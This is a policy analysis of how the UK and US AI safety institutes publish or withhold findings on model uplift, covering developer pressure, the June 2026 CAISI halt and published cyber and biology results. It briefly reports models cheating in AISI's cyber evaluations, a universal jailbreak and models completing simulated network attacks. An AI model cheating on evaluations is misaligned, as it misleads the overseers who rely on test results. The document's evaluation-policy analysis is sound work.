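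The comparison with drug trials fails in several ways. A drug company that initiates a trial usually designs and pays for it. AISI designs its own tests with public money, and the developer supplies only the model and technical help, so the developer has a weaker claim to control the results. Some secrecy about uplift is also legitimate, unlike hiding a drug's side effects, because details of a successful test could help an attacker. Finally, Gøtzsche and colleagues counted the rights sponsors had on paper but did not measure how often sponsors used them to suppress or change a result.

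The Danish researchers could count these rights because ethics committees had the protocols on file. No outside body is known to hold the institutes' agreements with developers in a form researchers could study.

### The case for letting developers see drafts

Developers know their models better than any visiting tester, so they can catch real mistakes. In METR's October review, Anthropic's comments made the wording clearer and improved the method without changing any conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, while "preventing undue influence on conclusions". One way would be to take comments in writing and publish them with the testers' replies, after removing anything hazardous.

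Early sharing also gives developers time to fix flaws. If AISI published a jailbreak before telling the developer, attackers could use it until the developer fixed the flaw. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a British government answer saying that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that its findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment".

But this argument justifies only a limited delay. In the invented study, a developer can repair the safeguard that the trick defeats, but it can't patch the helpful-only model's 15 points of uplift in the same way. AISI could publish the 15 points at once and hold back the trick. Repairs may also be quick. OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. If the institute published at a fixed deadline, whether or not the developer was ready, the developer would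 have time for repairs but couldn't postpone a report indefinitely.

The third argument, that developers will share more if they can protect their secrets, is plausible. In the early 2026 pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and each could remove non-public information from the report. If AISI insisted on publishing everything, it might learn less about uplift. A complete report on a shallower test isn't obviously better for the public than a redacted report on a deeper one.

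### Softening findings to keep access

A tester that needs access to a developer's next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one, even if the developer has no right to change the tester's findings. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026) describe this as implicit pressure to avoid findings that might endanger future access. They therefore count an evaluator as fully independent only if it can also probe a system aggressively without risking its access.

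METR has been unusually open about how this works, acknowledging in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships with companies affected both the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It let companies leave silently and set "a relatively high bar" for resisting redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

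Those are respectable reasons to drop a claim, but a tester under this pressure may apply them more strictly to unflattering claims than to flattering ones. If testers require near-certain evidence to call a model dangerous but only reasonable evidence to call it safe, the published report will lean towards calling the model safe, even if every sentence is defensible. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its report suggests that it hid a major risk. Its caution about comparing companies would matter more in uplift work, where policymakers may need to know which company's model helps novices most.

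Neither AISI nor CAISI has made a comparable admission, and there is no direct evidence that either has softened a finding. Both have published unflattering results, which is evidence against a general habit of softening. The pressure on AISI has probably grown since it did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1. In one respect, both institutes are less exposed to this pressure than METR, because they are publicly funded whether or not developers cooperate and can test released models without permission.

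If findings are softened, the wording is more likely to change than the numbers. A tester would have to lie to report eight successes in ten attempts as four, but could soften the same result without lying by calling it "notable" instead of "alarming", or by comparing the model with a stronger predecessor so that the increase looks smaller. Counts, and tests whose thresholds AISI fixed before it saw the results, are therefore more trustworthy than adjectives.

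The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends a federal clearinghouse that would assign auditors to companies and pay them from industry fees. This would reduce the pressure on private testers, because an auditor that published unfavorable findings would not depend on the same company to hire it again. It would do little for AISI or CAISI, which would still need continued access to the same few developers' models.

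The institutes could more easily copy METR's redaction statements. With each report, AISI or CAISI could disclose whether the developer had a right to redact, delay or block it, whether the developer used that right, and whether the missing material affected the conclusions. METR has published such statements about Anthropic's models without revealing the redacted material, and Anthropic has continued to give it access.

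## When does the government itself withhold the findings?

In June 2026, American officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. CAISI kept testing, so a lack of access can't explain why it stopped publishing, and there is no sign that developers asked for the halt. By early December, CAISI did not appear to have resumed publishing assessments of American models. Britain has not imposed a general halt on AISI's publications, but AISI also withholds some results and rarely explains why.

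### The June 2026 halt

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. President Trump had signed the order a week earlier. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons.

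The White House neither confirmed nor denied the story. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". The Associated Press also found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing, so the halt is well established. The reasons for it are less certain because they still rest on the Journal's sources.

A dispute over which office should test models may also have motivated the halt. According to Gizmodo, some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. Developers had no obvious part in the decision, and OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week earlier. The halt also broke no known promise to the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for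 public transparency about testing.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, cites two sources who said CAISI kept testing after the halt. But no CAISI findings reached the public through developers either. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI. It is not publicly known whether CAISI found none, the developers left its findings out, or officials extended the halt to developers' documents.

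### Classified benchmarking and who decides what to share

The executive order told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to build a "classified benchmarking process". This cyber test determines which models the voluntary review framework covers. Because it is classified, outsiders can't see its questions, threshold or scores.

Under section 3(a), the agencies share these assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". That list does not include the public, and Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that even a developer has no guarantee of learning its own model's result. The developer's staff might also lack the security clearance to read it.

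The order doesn't make clear who decides when sharing is appropriate. The next sentence of the Federal Register text gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, after consulting other officials. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, took this to mean that the director decides what to share. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, took it to mean the director decides which models count as covered. Wiley's reading fits the grammar better, because the threshold is the only thing the previous sentence tells anyone to "determine." If Wiley is right, the order leaves the agencies to decide jointly about sharing, with no rule for settling disagreements.

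On either reading, the order doesn't forbid CAISI to publish its own work, which also covers biological and chemical risks, so officials halted CAISI's reports by choice. They reportedly described the halt as a pause during implementation. The classified tests and the framework were both due by 1 August, and the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but the reports did not resume. Officials may regard implementation as still under way, though they haven't said so publicly.

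### Questions from Congress

Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 30 June. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Budd's office, reproduces the letter. He supported the administration's cybersecurity aims and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, but asked that officials let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

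Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China's Communist Party, was more confrontational. In a letter of 13 August to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he demanded the "specific justifications" for blocking CAISI's reports, removing its directors and deleting the web page about its testing agreements. He asked for answers by 1 September. No reply to either letter appears to be public.

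Khanna also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered censorship and propaganda. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". Security concerns don't easily explain the omission, since a finding that a chatbot avoids discussing Tiananmen Square wouldn't help an attacker. But Khanna relied on press reports, and CAISI may have stopped running those tests rather than withheld the results.

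### CAISI's leadership and reporting line

CAISI lost two leaders in four months. The first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, arrived in April. Transformer wrote that the White House removed him after four days, partly because of the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* makes the change sound less abrupt, reporting that the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall for the job while Burns was still onboarding.

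Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months in the job. Khanna's letter cites public reports that the White House had ousted him too, but a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks before, took over as acting head of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November. These departures left CAISI without a full-time leader who could argue for ending the halt, but they can't have caused it, because Fall was in charge when it began.

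In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that officials had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, which the story does not identify. The AP's sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for current staff. Formally, CAISI still answers to NIST and the Commerce Department.

Critics told the AP that the arrangement might lead officials to alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. There is no evidence so far that anyone has altered a CAISI finding. The White House had also been deciding since June whether CAISI could publish, so the new arrangement may have changed less than it seems. But an informal reporting line makes it harder to find out who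 stopped a particular report, because instructions may leave no record.

### The Commerce Department's scientific integrity policy

On 19 August the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy without announcing the change. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* compared the new text with the January 2025 version, which was meant to ensure that findings "are not suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". The new text omits that language.

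The revised policy almost certainly applies to CAISI, although it doesn't mention CAISI by name. The Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) covers every bureau and office in the department and everyone who conducts or manages scientific work there. Its definition of science includes engineering and "evaluation science", which describes CAISI's work well. NIST may keep its own integrity rules as long as they don't conflict with the department's, so a stricter NIST rule against suppression could still protect CAISI's staff.

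The halt began ten weeks before the revision, so the revision did not cause it. The old wording may not have prohibited the halt either, because it banned suppression for political purposes and officials could have answered that their purpose was national security. But under the old policy, a CAISI scientist who disagreed could have cited a rule and filed a complaint. *The Sentence That Used to Protect*, a Platypus Economics newsletter article that compares the two texts, reports that the old policy gave scientists a formal way to record dissent and required a public annual report on complaints. Now offices send confidential reports twice a year to an integrity officer, who reports to the deputy secretary, a political appointee.

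The new policy still prohibits falsification, which includes omitting results in a way that makes the research record inaccurate. An official might break that rule by cutting an alarming biology result from a CAISI report and publishing the rest, but probably not by blocking the whole report, because there would be no misleading report to correct.

Most public criticism of the change has concerned economic and census data, including a letter to Lutnick that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in September. A separate federal regulation protects statistical agencies such as the Census Bureau from undue influence, but it doesn't cover CAISI, which is not a statistical agency.

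### What CAISI has published since June

The AP's statement that CAISI has "stopped publishing its research" is slightly too broad. In July, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. On 24 November, NIST issued CAISI's draft guidance on measuring uplift, which covers methods and does not assess any particular model.

Some of CAISI's work has also come out through a company. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI about chemistry work that could serve harmless or harmful ends. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions and reported in October that the best answered roughly 67% correctly. This is Scale's finding about what the models know. It doesn't show what CAISI concluded about any model or how much better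 a novice would do with one.

The halt seems to apply mainly to CAISI's assessments of American models. One exception for a Chinese model is weak evidence of this, particularly because CAISI did that assessment jointly with AISI, which might have published it anyway. If the pattern is real, readers will learn about the weaknesses of Chinese models but not American ones, and could wrongly conclude that American models are safer.

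### Britain's reasons for holding results back

AISI decides case by case what to publish and has said little about how it decides. Its clearest general statement is still the early policy summarised by techUK, which restricts proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

Hazardous biological detail clearly falls under that policy, which may explain why the British biology results of 2024 are missing. A report on an uplift study might identify the step where novices usually fail and the kind of advice that gets them past it. This information can stay dangerous for many years, because the biology doesn't change when a developer updates its model.

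Commercial confidentiality is a weaker reason to withhold findings, and usually a more temporary one. Developers may share less if AISI can't protect their secrets, but a secret design may be obsolete within months, and AISI could then publish what it had to leave out.

The techUK summary does not mention test questions, but AISI plainly wants to protect them, since it asks developers not to log its queries. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop when discussing DualChem that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the particular questions and score better without becoming generally more capable. After a leak, testers would have to write new questions and could no longer compare new models directly with old ones. This is a good reason to hide the questions, but not the scores. Scale kept its test data private and still published the models' results.

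### The security case for secrecy

An uplift finding can itself help an attacker. Suppose CAISI tested five models and found that one raised novices' success on a stand-in for a virology task from 10% to 25%, while the other four added nothing. If CAISI published this result, anyone planning an attack would know which model to use. Removing the protocol, the prompts and the name of the virus would not prevent this, because the useful information is the ranking, and a better study makes the ranking more reliable.

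Findings can also expose what the government can't detect. Merve Hickok, an AI policy researcher and critic of the order, acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't catch. Similarly, if biology testers with access to intelligence choose tasks that real attackers have struggled with, a list of those tasks would reveal where past attempts went wrong.

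Publishing a dangerous report is also irreversible, whereas officials who wrongly withhold a harmless one can release it later. It is reasonable to wait before publishing when models are improving quickly and nobody is sure which details matter. In June 2026, the government was dealing with models whose cyber abilities had alarmed even their developers.

One argument for halting all reports is that if CAISI withheld only the alarming ones, an attacker could identify the dangerous models by noticing which reports were missing. To hide that information, CAISI would also have to withhold some harmless reports.

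### Objections to the halt

Critics from both parties and outside government mostly accept that some details should stay secret, but they object to how much the halt covers. Budd argued that open findings help researchers and companies build better tests, and help American businesses avoid unsafe products. Businesses can't use warnings that only the NSA has read when they choose a model. Budd pointed to CAISI's published work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

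Hickok's main concern is accountability. The order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress, and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Outside researchers can't check how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it equally to every company. For new drugs and cars, by contrast, the government publishes at least some of its criteria, and courts and independent experts can eventually examine the records. Hickok also doubts that foreign governments will trust models on the word of an American intelligence agency.

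Britain's experience is a further reason to doubt that a complete halt was necessary. AISI handles equally dangerous material and tests many of the same American models. Since June it has published an unflattering account of how Anthropic and OpenAI models behaved in its cyber tests, and results from its December study of monitoring. These publications show that a government can report serious problems with named American models while withholding the hazardous parts. Neither was a biology uplift study, so they don't prove that such a study would be safe to publish.

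The security arguments for withholding findings are also weaker when the findings are older or less detailed. Attackers gain much less from a flaw that the developer has fixed, or from a result about a model that nobody can use any more. CAISI could publish the basic conditions of each test without ranking any models. It could also release older findings on a fixed schedule, such as after a one-year delay for every model, so that the timing would not single out the alarming ones. That would be too late for people deciding whether to use a new model, but it would let outsiders check whether past assurances had been right.

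Transformer describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write CAISI's role into law and authorise $20 million for the office. A legal mandate would help protect CAISI from being abolished, but it would not require anyone to publish findings unless Congress added that duty.

### How a general halt differs from a decision about one model

Suppose CAISI tests ten models and finds large uplift in three. If it withholds only those three reports, readers can tell from the missing reports which models are dangerous. If it withholds all ten, they can't tell, and a reader who already thought each model had a 30% chance of giving large uplift has no reason to change that estimate.

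In practice, CAISI might withhold the three alarming reports and also two harmless ones that contain trade secrets. Three of the five missing reports would then concern dangerous models, so a missing report would raise the chance that its model is dangerous from 30% to 60%. To interpret a missing report, a reader has to know how often the government withholds harmless results as well as alarming ones.

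CAISI's silence about an American model released since June is close to the case where it withholds everything. The halt alone is enough to explain the missing report, whatever CAISI found. The developer may also have refused access or objected to publication, but outsiders no longer need either explanation.

The halt may still be informative about frontier models in general. If the Journal's sources were right, officials imposed it because they were worried about what models like Mythos could do. That is modest evidence that the government took the danger seriously in June, particularly of cyber attacks. It is poor evidence about any model released later, and it does not measure how much a novice would gain.

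If officials began letting CAISI publish reassuring reports on some American models, readers would have reason to worry about the others. AISI already decides case by case what to publish, so readers can learn something from what it leaves out. When it publishes cyber results for most major models but not for one it is known to have tested, the omission is a stronger reason for suspicion than a missing CAISI report.

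## What have the institutes published about uplift, and what is missing?

By early December 2026, AISI and CAISI appear to have published only one figure for how much AI models help people with a dangerous biological, chemical or cyber task. AISI produced this figure by comparing non-experts who had AI models with non-experts who had only the internet, and it did not name the models. Nearly everything else the institutes have published about dangerous abilities is a score for a model working alone. The most detailed scores come from simulated cyber attacks. Most of CAISI's reports concern Chinese models.

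### The one published uplift figure

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes a study in which non-experts wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recreating a virus, a process called viral recovery. One group used frontier models and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with the models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

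AISI grades protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. It checked this grading by carrying out selected protocols with real samples in a wet lab.

Odds are not the same as probabilities. If p is a group's success rate, its odds are:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

AISI published the ratio but neither group's success rate, so readers can't calculate the uplift in percentage points. The table shows what a ratio of 4.7 would mean for three hypothetical starting rates.

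| Success with the internet alone | Success with a model | Uplift | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 7 points | 4.4 |
| 10% | 34% | 24 points | 3.4 |
| 40% | 76% | 36 points | 1.9 |

Whatever the starting rate, the uplift is at most about 37 percentage points. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely", which is roughly right only if very few people in the internet group succeeded. Transformer also wrote that AISI had tested the capability in a wet lab. AISI reported trying out some protocols there, but did not report that the non-experts carried out their own.

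The result is unlikely to be due to chance. If 2.8 to 7.9 is a 95% interval from a simple comparison, its width implies at least 130 protocols in each group. The result is good evidence that models available by October 2025 helped non-experts with one written step. It doesn't show how much more a new model helps than an older one, because the comparison group had no AI.

### From written protocols to laboratory work

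UK AISI's claim about practical work is much harder to assess. The institute wrote that in its internal studies "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, but it gave no success rate, number of participants or comparison group. Novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, or the more diligent novices may have asked more questions and would have done better anyway.

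UK AISI said it aimed to release more of these results, but ten months later it had apparently not done so. The list of posts on its website, which ran to 26 October 2026, included no such study and no second Trends Report.

A trial from outside government shows what AISI's laboratory claim lacks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports on 153 novices who spent eight weeks in a laboratory. Novices with mid-2025 frontier models were not statistically significantly more likely to complete all three core tasks than those without. The models seemed to help modestly with individual tasks, some of which novices with a model finished earlier or in fewer attempts. Active Site had deliberately made the conditions very hard, and concluded only that a large effect was unlikely.

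The trial and AISI's figure are compatible, because a novice can write a feasible protocol and still ruin the experiment. But the trial is better evidence about laboratory uplift, since it had a comparison group and its main result was published despite being null.

AISI's other biology results come from testing models on their own. On its open-ended biology questions, experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% and the best models scored up to about 61%. On questions about troubleshooting experiments, experts scored 44% and the best models about 83%. Models could also find the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to design the whole plasmid. These scores make uplift more plausible.

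The Trends Report also states that AISI found a universal jailbreak for the safeguards on every system it tested. Finding one that worked for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

### Simulated network attacks

The cyber findings are newer and more precise, and AISI usually names the model. Its main test is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete.

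Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published later that month, called the model a step up over earlier frontier models and reported that it had finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic gave that version to its partners too.

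With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer version had improved, since the older one never solved it.

The institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 gives the best comparison between open and closed models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the files that let anyone run it, by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps. The most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a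 month earlier, averaged 11.

The institutes also ran ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker chooses. The most cyber-capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

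UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their cyber tests. Their simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and was deliberately built with a route through it. They concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

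None of these tests included novices, but the results allow a rough estimate of uplift if a novice can hand the whole attack to the model. A novice with only a search engine would almost never finish a task that takes an expert 20 hours, so Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts would mean an uplift of about 10 percentage points on this network. With so few attempts, the true figure could be anywhere from under 1 to about 45. The novice would also have to get into the network first.

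Two other UK AISI findings affect how far to trust cyber scores. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may have come from shortcuts that wouldn't work on a real target. It also found that models could solve harder tasks when given more computing power, so scores from tests that tightly limit computing power may be too low.

Also in July, UK AISI tested two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Closed models therefore keep their advantage over models that attackers can download for only a matter of months.

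### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI's reports compare Chinese models with American ones and contain no studies of human uplift. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had solved 40% of the Cybench hacking challenges, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. In an evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier overall.

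After officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing, it released at least one model report besides the Kimi K3 assessment. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, and NIST's news list for CAISI has a later item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August.

The biology result in the GLM-5.2 report is about the model's safeguards, though readers could easily mistake it for evidence of uplift. CAISI asked the model sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them, in more detail, than the American models did. But the test measured "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a long and completely wrong answer could score as well as a correct one.

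Scale AI's research lead told FedScoop that the DualChem chemistry questions were meant to study how much uplift a novice can get. Only models answered them, so the results don't measure a novice's uplift. The models were right about half the time on average, and they usually answered even when they had identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

### The published record

The table lists the main findings from AISI and CAISI on dangerous abilities between May 2024 and early December 2026.

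| Published | Models | Release and access | Risks reported | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, May 2024 | Five, unnamed | Already public | Cyber, chemistry, biology, agents, safeguards | Model names; human uplift |
| AISI and CAISI, November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tested before release; published 28 days after | Cyber, biology, software, safeguards | British biology results; human uplift |
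| AISI and CAISI, December 2024 | o1 | Tested before release; published 13 days after | Cyber, biology | British biology results; safeguards; human uplift |
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | After release; open models | Cyber, agent hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship | Biological and chemical uplift |
| CAISI, December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 36 days after release; open model | Cyber, general science, censorship | Biological and chemical misuse |
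| AISI, December 2025 (Trends Report) | More than 30, unnamed | Mixed | Biology (including human uplift), chemistry, cyber, safeguards | Model names; success rates; numbers from laboratory studies |
| AISI, April and May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, two versions | Closed model with limited release | Cyber | Biology and chemistry |
| AISI, around the end of April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Closed model; soon after release | Cyber | Biology and chemistry |
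| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | After release; open model on CAISI's own servers | Cyber, general science | Biological and chemical misuse; safeguards |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | After release; open models | Cyber | Biology and chemistry |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 31 days after release; open model on CAISI's own servers | Cyber, agent hijacking, refusals in cyber and biology | Accuracy of biology answers; human uplift |
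| AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 7 days after release; hosted version | Cyber | Biology and chemistry |
| AISI, August to December 2026 | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and others | Mixed | Unsanctioned behaviour; how hard models are to monitor | Uplift |
| AISI, October 2026 | Coding agents and open protein models | Mixed | Rebuilding biological AI tools; filtering of training data | Effect on novices |

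### How many of CAISI's 40 evaluations are public?

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations. NIST didn't say that CAISI had published all of them. Some websites later stated that it had published all 40, but the public record doesn't support that claim.

By that date, CAISI and its predecessor appear to have published five model evaluations: the two joint tests of 2024 and one report each on DeepSeek's earlier models, Kimi K2 Thinking, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is less than one in eight of the more than 40 evaluations.

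The exact share depends on what NIST counted. The sentence before the figure describes CAISI's agreements with developers, so "such evaluations" may mean only tests under those agreements. CAISI had no known agreement with DeepSeek or Moonshot, so tests of their models would not count, and the two joint tests would be the only public ones, less than 5% of the total.

A more generous count includes every model for which CAISI published a score. The five reports assess seven models, and the three on Chinese models add scores for seven American ones, including GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. That makes at least 14, or about a third of the 40. Many of the 40 may have been quick benchmark runs, since CAISI used scores from 35 models for one chart in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of these counts adds a human uplift study.

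UK AISI has published a similarly small part of its work with the models named. It had tested more than 30 systems by December 2025, but the posts it listed had named only a handful. Three of those were Anthropic models in a study of misaligned behaviour rather than uplift.

### Why AISI names models in cyber but not in biology

AISI left the models unnamed in both its cyber and biology results in May 2024 and in the Trends Report. In 2026 it began publishing separate cyber results for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and others, but published nothing comparable for biology.

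The cost of human studies may explain why there isn't an uplift figure for each model, but it doesn't explain why question scores are missing, since those are cheap to produce. UK AISI wrote that every frontier model it tested could now beat human experts at troubleshooting, so it evidently has a score for each of them. AISI also publishes human studies on other subjects. Its experiments on AI persuasion appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025, and in February 2026 it released a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity.

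Pressure from developers is also a poor explanation for what is missing, because AISI has published findings that both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models can take over a simulated network.

The danger of the information explains the record better. Naming the most helpful model for biology would point attackers to it, but UK AISI has already done the same for cyber attackers by naming the models best at breaking into networks. It may have done so because defenders gain more from cyber findings. A company that learns what Mythos Preview can do can fix its software and watch its network more closely, while a hospital can't protect its patients from a new virus in the same way. UK AISI has also published advice with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on using AI for defence.

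AISI's two biology posts of October 2026 are consistent with this explanation. In one, AISI found that filtering training data made open protein models safer, but that further training might undo the effect. In the other, it tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Both results are useful to safeguard designers, but neither ranks chatbots by how much they would help a novice make a virus.

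In the 2024 joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American institute published the model's biology scores on a public question set, while AISI withheld its own findings. AISI may therefore be cautious mainly about its private tests, whose tasks are closer to real misuse.

### Why CAISI mostly reports on Chinese models

CAISI and its predecessor appear to have published eight model reports, if the GLM-5.3 item counts as a report, and at least six of them concern Chinese models. One reason is that these models are easy to access. For example, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not refuse access, limit the testing time or see the questions.

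It can't be the whole reason, because OpenAI has also released an open model, gpt-oss. CAISI could have tested gpt-oss the same way and published a separate report, but the model appears only as a comparison in the DeepSeek and Kimi K2 reports. CAISI could also buy access to closed American models like any other customer and report on the versions the public uses.

CAISI's instructions help explain what it publishes. According to NIST, the administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to "publish evaluations" of frontier models from China. The plan also directs CAISI to assess American systems, but NIST's summary doesn't include a duty to publish those assessments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates", a claim that a report on an American model's weaknesses would not have supported.

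CAISI had already published three reports in a row on Chinese models before the June 2026 halt, so the halt can't have started that pattern, though it may have helped prolong it.

Even after the halt, CAISI published some results for American models in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The ExploitBench scores were 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5, 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. Ordinary customers can't do that, so the developers presumably cooperated, and CAISI was still able to publish the scores under their confidentiality terms.

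The American models still had their refusal training, so their scores may understate what they can do. Small gaps between scores also mean little. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench changed from 21.4% to 24% in the joint Kimi K3 report six days later.

The same report has no equivalent for biology. It covers how often American models refuse sensitive biological questions, but not how good their answers would be without safeguards. CAISI has published neither a separate report on biological uplift from a current American model nor a score for it in a report on a Chinese competitor.

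## How should silence or a narrow finding change an estimate of uplift?

AISI and CAISI have published only a small share of their evaluations, so anyone estimating a particular model's uplift usually has to interpret a missing report or a report about some other risk. A missing report can raise the estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending mainly on whether the people who control publication release alarming results more readily than reassuring ones. The three silences that matter most here seem to justify very little change in the estimate.

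### The likelihood ratio

The method needs a yes-or-no claim, such as "this model gives novices large uplift", and a fixed meaning for "large", for example 15 percentage points on a stated task. The reader starts with a probability that the claim is true and converts it to odds by dividing it by the probability that the claim is false. A probability of 30% becomes odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, then gives:

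odds after silence = odds before × P(silence | uplift) ÷ P(silence | no uplift)

P(silence | uplift) is the probability that no finding appears if the model gives large uplift, and P(silence | no uplift) is the same probability if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate of uplift, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. The reader multiplies the prior odds of large uplift by this ratio to get the new odds, then divides the new odds by one plus the new odds to get a probability.

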